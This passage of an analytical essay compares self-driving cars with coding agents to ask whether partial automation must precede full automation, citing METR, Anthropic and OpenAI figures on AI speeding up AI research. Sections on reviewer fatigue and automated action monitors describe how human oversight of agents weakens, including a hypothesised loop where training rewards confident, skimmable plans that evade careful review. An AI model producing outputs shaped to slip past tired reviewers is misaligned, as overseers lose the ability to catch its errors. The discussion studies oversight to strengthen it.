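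If the company removes the reviewer on the first route, the rate rises to one in 2,500, which is still 25 times lower than on the second route with a person watching. The company might therefore reasonably move to full automation early on the first route. On the second, even a supervised agent may be too dangerous. The calculation assumes that each safeguard catches a fixed share of the mistakes that reach it, but a mistake that the tests miss because nobody imagined it may well get past the reviewer too.

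A company can also often turn the second job into the first by having the agent write its database commands as a script and test them on a copy of the database. A car can't test a left turn this way, because there is no copy of the street with the same oncoming drivers.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla until 2022, thinks software resembles driving more than these differences suggest. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy replied that it was not finished. Carnegie Mellon had shown a truck driving itself in 1986, and after a perfect ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014, he had thought the technology was very close. He said that in tasks where failure has serious consequences, it is easy to build a demonstration but hard to build a product,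 because a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine of reliability. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

He thinks production software has the same property, since a mistake can open a security hole and leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He considers the potential harm from bad software "almost unbounded", while a car crash hurts a limited number of people. He makes an exception for much of what programmers call vibe coding, in which a person describes a program to a model and accepts the result without studying the code. He adds that failures in many other jobs may not be as harmful either.

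That exception matters for the claim that partial automation is a necessary step. Someone who asks an agent for a program to seat her wedding guests, and never reads the code, has skipped supervision entirely. She can do this because a mistake, such as putting two cousins at the wrong table, is easy to fix.

Patel objected that a coding agent would be very hard to release if it could make a serious mistake only once in seven years, though he said software might not need that standard. He then conceded that an agent produces code so fast that it does seven years' worth of work in much less time. A thousand copies working at a human pace would do that much work in about two and a half days.

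He also argued that much of the decade of work on self-driving had gone into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Adapting them to a new kind of work might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already had so much of what they needed, because they still had many gaps. He also noted that software engineering involves far more kinds of task than driving does.

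Patel's strongest point was that every extra robotaxi requires a car, while another session of an AI model costs little. Karpathy agreed that working with bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. But the low cost of copies helps more with deploying a good agent than with building one.

Andrej Karpathy expected agents to need about a decade before they could work like employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought this was far too long, because investment was enormous and AI was already speeding up AI research. He also thought that Waymo already "works great". Karpathy said his estimate came from intuition. It also roughly matches his experience at Tesla, since four more nines at that pace would take seven to ten years. However, he was describing the agents of 2025, which have improved quickly since, and software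 developers can gain nines from better checks as well as better models.

Elsewhere in the interview, Karpathy spoke more directly to whether intermediate steps are necessary, saying that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to get "the full thing too early". At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It learned almost nothing, because random clicking so rarely earned a reward. Such agents became practical only once researchers could build them on large language models. The necessary step before computer-using agents was therefore a model trained on text from the internet, rather than an agent that did part of the job under supervision.

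### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano (2023), an AI alignment researcher, drew more cautious lessons from self-driving after losing money betting on it. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, and he made about a dozen similar bets. He judged that the first service that might have counted was Waymo's in Phoenix in 2022. In April 2016 he had put the probability at 60%. He later thought that 30% to 40% would have been sensible on the same evidence, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

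He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it appears from benchmark scores, and he expected the same throughout machine learning. But he expected reliability to be less of an obstacle in software engineering than in driving. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, because most of it is easy and the main thing is not to fail in rare moments. Software engineers can write tests and think carefully about their code, instead of making a long series of snap judgements with no chance to check them.

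Christiano and Karpathy may have had different work in mind. Christiano's description fits a programmer who checks a change before release, while Karpathy's fits an engineer with access to a live database. But Christiano's argument is also about how people do the job now. Software engineering could become more like driving if companies use agents to make far more changes than anyone can check.

A reply under the post that appears to be Christiano's gave a median forecast of two and a half years, or early 2026, for driverless services in ten of the 50 largest American cities. That was not far off, as Waymo was in at least eight cities by then and in 13 or more areas by November.

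Another commenter argued from self-driving that there is a huge gap between assistance and full autonomy, and therefore expected AI assistants long before AI systems that could replace workers. This is a good reason to expect partial automation first, since it does not need to be as reliable, but it does not show that assistants help to produce the systems that replace workers. The Wright brothers ran a bicycle shop before they built aeroplanes, but that does not make bicycles a necessary step towards aircraft.

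### Levels of autonomy for agents

Researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of driving as well as its lessons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) directly on SAE's, according to a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), *Defining AI Agents*. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built theirs around the user's role instead. Scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea vehicles remotely.

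| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the agent does | Feng and colleagues: what the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single task, with direct oversight of everything else | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take control at any time | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Consultant: gives advice and preferences |
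| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off on important actions |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Observer: reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The SAE-based scale can only be applied to a job whose tasks can be listed. SAE divides driving into a few known parts, such as steering and watching the road. Software engineering has no agreed list of tasks, so it's unclear when an agent does "most" of the work.

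It also assumes that someone can define the circumstances in which the agent works alone. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, a 2020 proposal for legal AI, points out how much SAE's levels rely on the operating domain. Without a defined domain, a system would have to be autonomous everywhere or not at all. For a robotaxi, the domain might be a set of streets between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The category "routine bug fixes" has no such boundary, and a fix can turn out not to be routine after the agent has started.

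SAE's levels also leave the choice of destination to a person, even at Level 5. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) explains that the levels cover the operational and tactical parts of driving but not the strategic part. Deciding what to build or which experiment to run is a large part of software and research work, so an agent that "performs all tasks" would do something that SAE never tried to classify.

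Both kinds of scale run from less autonomy to more, but Feng and colleagues reject reading that order as a timetable. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To illustrate this, they take one agent, with the same model and tools, and ask it at each of the five levels to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report. Their framework does not require a developer to release the Level 1 version first.

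The proposed test fits less well with the idea that designers choose an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement until it succeeds often enough, and assigns a level based on the least help it needed. Like miles per intervention for a car, this measures what the agent can do, whatever level its designers chose.

Level 3 automation may be more workable in software than on the road. At Level 3 of the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent works alone in some conditions and decides when to return control to a person, much like a Level 3 car. Carmakers have struggled to sell that arrangement, partly because the handoff has to happen within seconds at speed. A coding agent that needs a password can usually stop and wait, for days if necessary. But it still has to recognise that it needs help, and Feng and colleagues list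 this as an unsolved problem for agents that seek approval only for important actions.

### When reviewers stop reviewing

Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will disengage and start approving things without thinking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is already happening. They use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to summarise how Bainbridge's irony applies to agents.

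A review of other research found that users who repeatedly have to click "approve" develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve. A study by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became mentally distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to fix. Others have complained publicly that supervising coding agents is mind-numbing.

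This resembles the driver's fading attention, but the cause is somewhat different. A driver has too little to do for hours and then too little time to react, whereas a reviewer has plenty of time for any one change but may have too many changes to review. If an agent writes 5,000 lines a day and she can carefully read 300 an hour, she needs almost 17 hours to review each day's output, so she will skim or trust the tests. In the online shop, that would remove one of the three safeguards, even though the company's chart would still show it.

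The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Much of it is self-reported or comes from studies of other activities, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures whether reviewers miss more of an agent's errors after six months than in their first week. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's user must authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise those actions well.

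They also describe how poor review could damage the next model. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the underlying data problem is familiar from cars, where the system's bad driving looks good in the data when a distracted driver fails to intervene. This problem weakens the speed version of the claim, which relies on supervision to produce useful corrections. It also complicates the advice from Zou and colleagues, because a team of people and agents is safer only if the people still notice mistakes.

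Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a unit of work before asking for review, rotating reviewers, having them regularly do the work without AI, and adding a second check for important actions. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would measure *c*, the share of failures that a supervisor catches, which none of the driving studies measured. A software company can do this safely by hiding a bug in a test change, but a carmaker would endanger its customers if it made their cars steer wrongly on the road to see whether they noticed.

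## Coding agents and the automation of AI research

The automation of programming has advanced in roughly the steps that many people expected for driving. In 2021 AI tools suggested ways to finish a line of code, by 2023 they were answering questions in a chat window, and now coding agents work for hours while the programmer does something else. Programming is therefore the field where full automation seems most likely to grow out of partial automation. But the order of events doesn't show that the early tools made the later ones possible, since both may have come from better general models.

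AI companies also use coding agents to develop AI. An agent that does part of an AI researcher's job can help build one that does all of it. This gives partial automation a route to full automation that cars lack, since a car with lane-keeping can't help design a driverless one.

### From finishing lines to working for hours

The code-hosting site GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. It ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained further on public code. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or the rest of the function, which the programmer could accept or ignore. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a short program from a description, but the user had to copy it into a file, run it and paste any error message back, steps that a coding agent does itself.

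Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes similar stages at the company, which makes the Claude models. Its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write whole files. The amount of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024.

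Chatbots therefore made no visible difference to this measure. Counting lines is crude, as Anthropic admits, but a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, also found no speedup. The tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models do speed developers up. It could no longer measure by how much, because some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the follow-up, which it says may have put off others.

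### What the assistants passed on

Codex learned to program from code that people had published for their own reasons, before there was an assistant to collect data from. Assistants later produced training data too. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its completion model on data about which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But this improved only code completion, and records of accepted suggestions contain little information about how to do longer tasks, such as tracking down a bug for three hours.

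Developers can train agents for longer tasks without needing customers, by giving them programming problems and rewarding solutions that pass automatic tests. This is the same kind of reinforcement learning that Waymo uses in its simulator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Useful coding agents followed within about a year, so they probably owe more to better general models than to data from code completion.

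Assistants also brought in money. In early 2025, 37.2% of queries to Claude concerned computing and mathematical work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic did not sell a completion tool, but the makers of Cursor and Copilot paid to use its models. That income helped, but it was probably not necessary, because Anthropic and OpenAI also raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, as Waymo did.

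The evidence on users' habits is mixed. In the same Axios report, 57% of Claude's use was back-and-forth collaboration with a person, and 43% was delegation of a whole task. Among businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. That figure describes how customers asked for the work and doesn't show whether anyone checked it. At OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using over $600 worth of computation a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People who had used assistants for years changed their habits within months, presumably because the agents had begun to work.

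Coding assistants supplied income, some data and users who knew what a language model was, but agents' ability to work for hours came mostly from other sources. A model too weak to work alone is still worth selling as an assistant, which is enough to explain why assistants came before agents.

### Two attempts to skip the assistant

Cognition, a start-up, tried to start with full automation. In March 2024 it announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin combined a language model with a command line, a code editor and a browser, and customers were supposed to give it whole tasks, as they would a colleague. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs from real software projects. The best earlier system had solved about 2% without help.

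That was a big improvement, but Devin still failed six times out of seven. When researchers at the company Answer.AI spent a month with Devin, it completed three of their 20 tasks, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on three. They couldn't tell in advance which tasks it would complete, so they couldn't restrict it to tasks it could do reliably. Cognition had started with an autonomous agent and later added tools for assisting programmers. In April 2025 it released a version that let programmers plan and edit alongside the agent, and in July it bought Windsurf, an AI code editor.

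The weakness of 2024's models explains Devin's early trouble more simply than Cognition's lack of an earlier assistant product does. Models have since gone from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the highest possible score, and agents with the same basic tools as Devin now do much of Anthropic's programming. Cognition had the right design about a year early. Owning a code editor in 2023 would not have given it a better model, though it might have given the company something to sell while it waited for one, as driver assistance did for Tesla.

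AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, skipped the assistant stage. During its development it never advised a human player, and nobody corrected its moves. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had first learned from games between strong human players. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After about four hours of training it was stronger at chess than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest.

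This is a counterexample to the product version of the claim and, at least for learning, to the supervision version. But chess has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an automatic score. Some parts of AI research are like this. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Choosing a research question has no comparable score, and it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

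### How far autonomy has gone

METR measures autonomy by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It determines each task's length by timing programmers it hires. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, for instance, took the programmers about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours two years later, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

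A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Its 80% horizon is then about 0.32*h*, and its 99% horizon about 0.0145*h*. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability, but only 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

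The gap between the two horizons can be wider than the formula predicts. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes. The formula would then put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Agents evidently fail at some short tasks too, so a long horizon doesn't mean an agent is dependable. According to Anthropic, the 50% and 80% horizons have been growing at a similar pace. Both cover only coding tasks, which *METR Time Horizons* notes are a focus of AI companies.

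The companies' internal figures cover real work, but they are self-reported. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is a share of lines, so it doesn't show who decided what to build or who checked the result.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 no person is involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

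Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. A researcher who thinks about a problem on her way to work leaves no trace in Slack, so the index may exaggerate Claude's share. Even if the index is accurate, AL4 is partial automation, because a person supervises.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Errors in individual actions are therefore caught mostly by automated systems, though people may still judge the finished work, as a programmer does when she reviews a change the next morning.

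OpenAI's figures show more directly how much help agents need. The company says it has built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. As with safety drivers, some interventions were probably unnecessary. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes, which may well have been the messier ones. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran its agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

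### Choosing what to work on

Agents still fall short mainly in research judgment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

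According to Anthropic, Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals. The agents' success on the safety problem fits this, since people gave them both the question and the measure used to score their work.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour, showed various models the work so far, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, compared the models' answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

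The 64% sounds better than it is, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64%. It suggests that models can get better at judgment, though it doesn't show that a model can plan a year of research.

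### What METR found at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from outside the companies, although Anthropic controlled what the public could see. For 11 weeks ending on October 29, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI.

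Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that this help advanced research more than fully autonomous contributions did. If METR is right, partial automation alone has roughly doubled the pace of progress. No one has shown a comparable effect for driver assistance. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

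Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

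Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, they put their productivity with the best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a person's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they were more careful.

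### Why a faster researcher is not a faster laboratory

Some of the gap between 12 and two may be exaggeration, but a simple formula shows why a large gap is possible anyway. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

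Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for several values of *p* and *s*.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Automating the last 5% raises the speed-up modestly, from 6.9 to 10, when AI works ten times as fast as people, but multiplies it by about 50 when AI works 1,000 times as fast. The value of this final step therefore depends on how fast AI is at everything else. In the cost model of Li and colleagues, each improvement saved less than the one before, whereas here the final one can be worth the most.

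In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky considers a weak point in his own argument about how AI could transform the economy, which is that AI might automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or be able to run them but have to wait for a regulator's permission. The remaining 1% could then hold back everything else. Karnofsky accepts this, but replies that explosive growth needs extreme automation only in a fairly small set of activities, not in the whole economy. AI research is a good candidate for that set, since most of it happens on computers, but its experiments would still take time and computing power even if labour were cheap.

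In the formula, *p* is the share of working time that the sped-up tasks took before AI. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code, so using it as *p* would wrongly give a speed-up of 3.6 times. Suppose researchers spent half their time programming before AI, and the 80% of lines that Claude writes would have taken 80% of that half. Then *p* is 40%, and making that part ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast. Even 1.6 may be too high, since Claude writes many lines that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

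The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A researcher who can produce code quickly may run five quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. In July, METR (2026) used an economic model that allows for this. Under that model, a researcher who spent half her time programming and now produces eight times as much code becomes 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. All these figures assume that new code is equivalent to old code, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing.

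Anthropic's agents already write code faster than people can review it, which makes human review a bottleneck. The company has added an automated reviewer, which it calculates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automating more of the review would raise *p*, but it would also remove the people who were supposed to catch mistakes. Those people may already be approving changes they don't have time to read.

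### Research that builds its own successor

In AI research, unlike in driving, *p* and *s* need not stay fixed, because a better coding agent helps researchers build the next model, which makes a better agent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) relates an anecdote from a July 2025 workshop, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to create about 1,000 training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. The anecdote shows how a partly automated process can produce training material for its successor. Waymo's simulator also produces training material for its driving model, but better driving doesn't improve the simulator.

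This kind of loop can still slow down, because the easy improvements come first and each new one takes more research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the feedback would outpace this growing difficulty if AI did all the research and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. The answer depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

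A small model shows why *r* = 1 is the dividing line. Let *A* be the quality of the software, measured by how much research it can do on the same hardware, and *R* the total research effort so far. By the definition of *r*, *A* is proportional to *R*ʳ. Because AI does the research, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *A*. It follows that each doubling of *A* takes

2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and it slows down.

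Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition methods at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18. They conclude that *r* is probably above one. But past researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments, and if some of their progress came from that, *r* would be lower with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson recognise that limited computing power and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but think that more efficient experiments and training could overcome both.

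Their argument assumes full automation. As long as people do part of the work, research effort cannot grow in proportion to *A*, because the human share limits it, as in Amdahl's law. A partly automated research loop is therefore weaker than a fully automated one, but it can still make full automation arrive sooner. In September 2026 Cunningham and co-authors found that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. This is consistent with METR's doubling, because progress can be faster than it used to be without accelerating indefinitely.

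### Must a weaker system come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect partial automation before full automation. Before anyone builds an AI that can do all of some valuable job, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy before it reached its full power. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

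A common objection is that evolution produced humans, who built a civilisation, soon after apes, who did not. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build civilisations, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful work. AlphaZero is a harder case, because it went from a weak player to a strong one within hours and nobody used the weak version. So his argument makes it likely that weaker systems will exist, but it doesn't show that they will last long enough to matter or that stronger systems need them. In AI research, weaker systems have already existed for years and are heavily used.

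The participants in Toner's workshop disagreed about how the automation of AI research would proceed. Some expected AI to take over more of the research until none was left for people. Others expected automation to continue but its gains to dwindle. A third view was that a few tasks that were hard to automate would hold back the rest. On a fourth view, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and machines cannot yet do, so research becomes very fast without becoming fully automated. Partial automation would then be permanent, as it has been in airliners.

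In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much full automation would add. They imagine an AI company with as much computing power as a normal one, but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and no researchers above today's median. Most people would expect it to achieve far less than a normal company. By symmetry, they argue, a company with 50 times the staff, 50 times the time and only world-class researchers should achieve far more. Greenblatt's best guess is that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast. The symmetry may fail because extra labour can run into limits without more computing power. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference, since AI research has made progress with enormously different amounts of computing power.

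Forecasters have recently underestimated what partial automation can do. Before METR's report, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

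*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the company's research intern as a stepping stone to a full research system planned for 2028. That system would set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). This is the best case so far for the speed version of the claim, because the intern can do some of the work of building the researcher, but it is not evidence that the intern is necessary. Every leading AI company uses its own models in its research, so there is no equivalent of Waymo from which to judge how long the direct route would take.

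## What evidence would confirm or refute the claim

Nobody can properly test the speed version of the claim in AI research without a direct route to full automation to compare with. The other two versions are easier to test, because a single counterexample could refute either of them.

### What each version predicts

A driverless service from a company that had never sold a partial product would refute the product version of the claim, that a company must sell such a product before it can reach full automation. Waymo opened such a service in 2020, so the product version is false for taxis in a limited area, whatever Tesla achieves. A defender could make a narrower claim, for instance that no company will sell a private car that drives itself on almost any road without first selling an assisted one, but a single company doing so would refute that too.

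If the supervision version is true, people will have watched every fully automated system do its task before its release. How easy this is to refute depends on what counts as a new system. Waymo, for example, approves each software release separately. If each release is a new system, one that reached public roads after testing only in simulation would be a counterexample. If all releases are the same system, the safety drivers of 2015 count as supervision for every later release, and the claim is almost impossible to refute. It seems sensible to call a release new if the company would not rely on the old version's mileage as evidence that the new one is safe.

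A company could test whether simulation can replace the watched trial by listing the serious failures that simulation predicts before each trial, then comparing the list with what the safety drivers saw. If 30 releases in a row produced no serious failure that simulation had not predicted, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of one in the next release below about 10%. That risk is too high for a car on a freeway, but it might be acceptable for software that a company can withdraw within minutes. Waymo makes a similar check after release, using its crash record to validate the methods it used to approve the software.

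Crash records miss failures such as blocking an ambulance. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) therefore proposes that the first federal performance standards, which NHTSA is now drafting, require manufacturers to list situations in which the ordinary rules of driving may conflict with emergency directions, and to demonstrate what their cars would do. Engineers could simulate the listed situations before every release, though the list would not cover situations that nobody had foreseen.

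In software, an automatic monitor could replace the human supervisor. If a company deployed a newly trained agent under such a monitor from the first day, and nobody reviewed its work, that would refute, for that task, the claim that people must supervise a system before it can work without them. This would be so even if people had trained the monitor by reviewing earlier agents, because the claim is about supervising the new agent itself.

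### Why two companies cannot settle the speed version

Tesla looks slightly faster than Waymo if we count from each company's first project or product, but Waymo began as a Google research project, while Tesla's first product was already on sale. Other reasonable start and end points change the order.

| Period measured | Google and Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| First project or product to public driverless rides | 2009 to 2020, about 11 years | 2015 to 2026, a little over 10 years |
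| Commitment to full self-driving to public driverless rides | 2013 to 2020, about 7½ years | 2016 to 2026, a little over 9 years |
| First project or product to 7 million driverless miles | 2009 to 2023, about 14 years | 2015 to late 2026, about 11 years |

The commitments in the middle row are Google's decision to drop its freeway assistant and Tesla's announcement that its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Tesla's date in the last row is an estimate.

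The companies also had different advantages. Google started well before modern deep learning, with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a traffic light changed, according to Axios. Tesla could skip much of that work. Their sensors, budgets and resulting services also differed. Waymo opened its Chandler service to the general public, whereas Tesla began with a limited number of rides in Austin, according to Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026). Any of these differences could account for a year or two, about the size of the gaps in the table.

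Growth since launch is no better a measure. Kothari notes that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles, and that Tesla's robotaxis seem to be growing much faster. But Waymo drove most of those miles with safety drivers, while it was still developing the system. Tesla's customers did the equivalent driving, over billions of miles, before its robotaxi service opened. Dow (2026) reported Tesla's first million driverless miles in September, in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Those miles took about seven and a half months from the first rides without a monitor. That shows how fast Tesla can expand, but not how long the company would have taken to get there without selling Autopilot.

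The two histories also affected each other, since Tesla could follow Waymo's example and Waymo could buy radar that carmakers had made cheap. Studying more companies would help only if they had developed independently, but later companies always learn from earlier ones.

### The companies that dropped out

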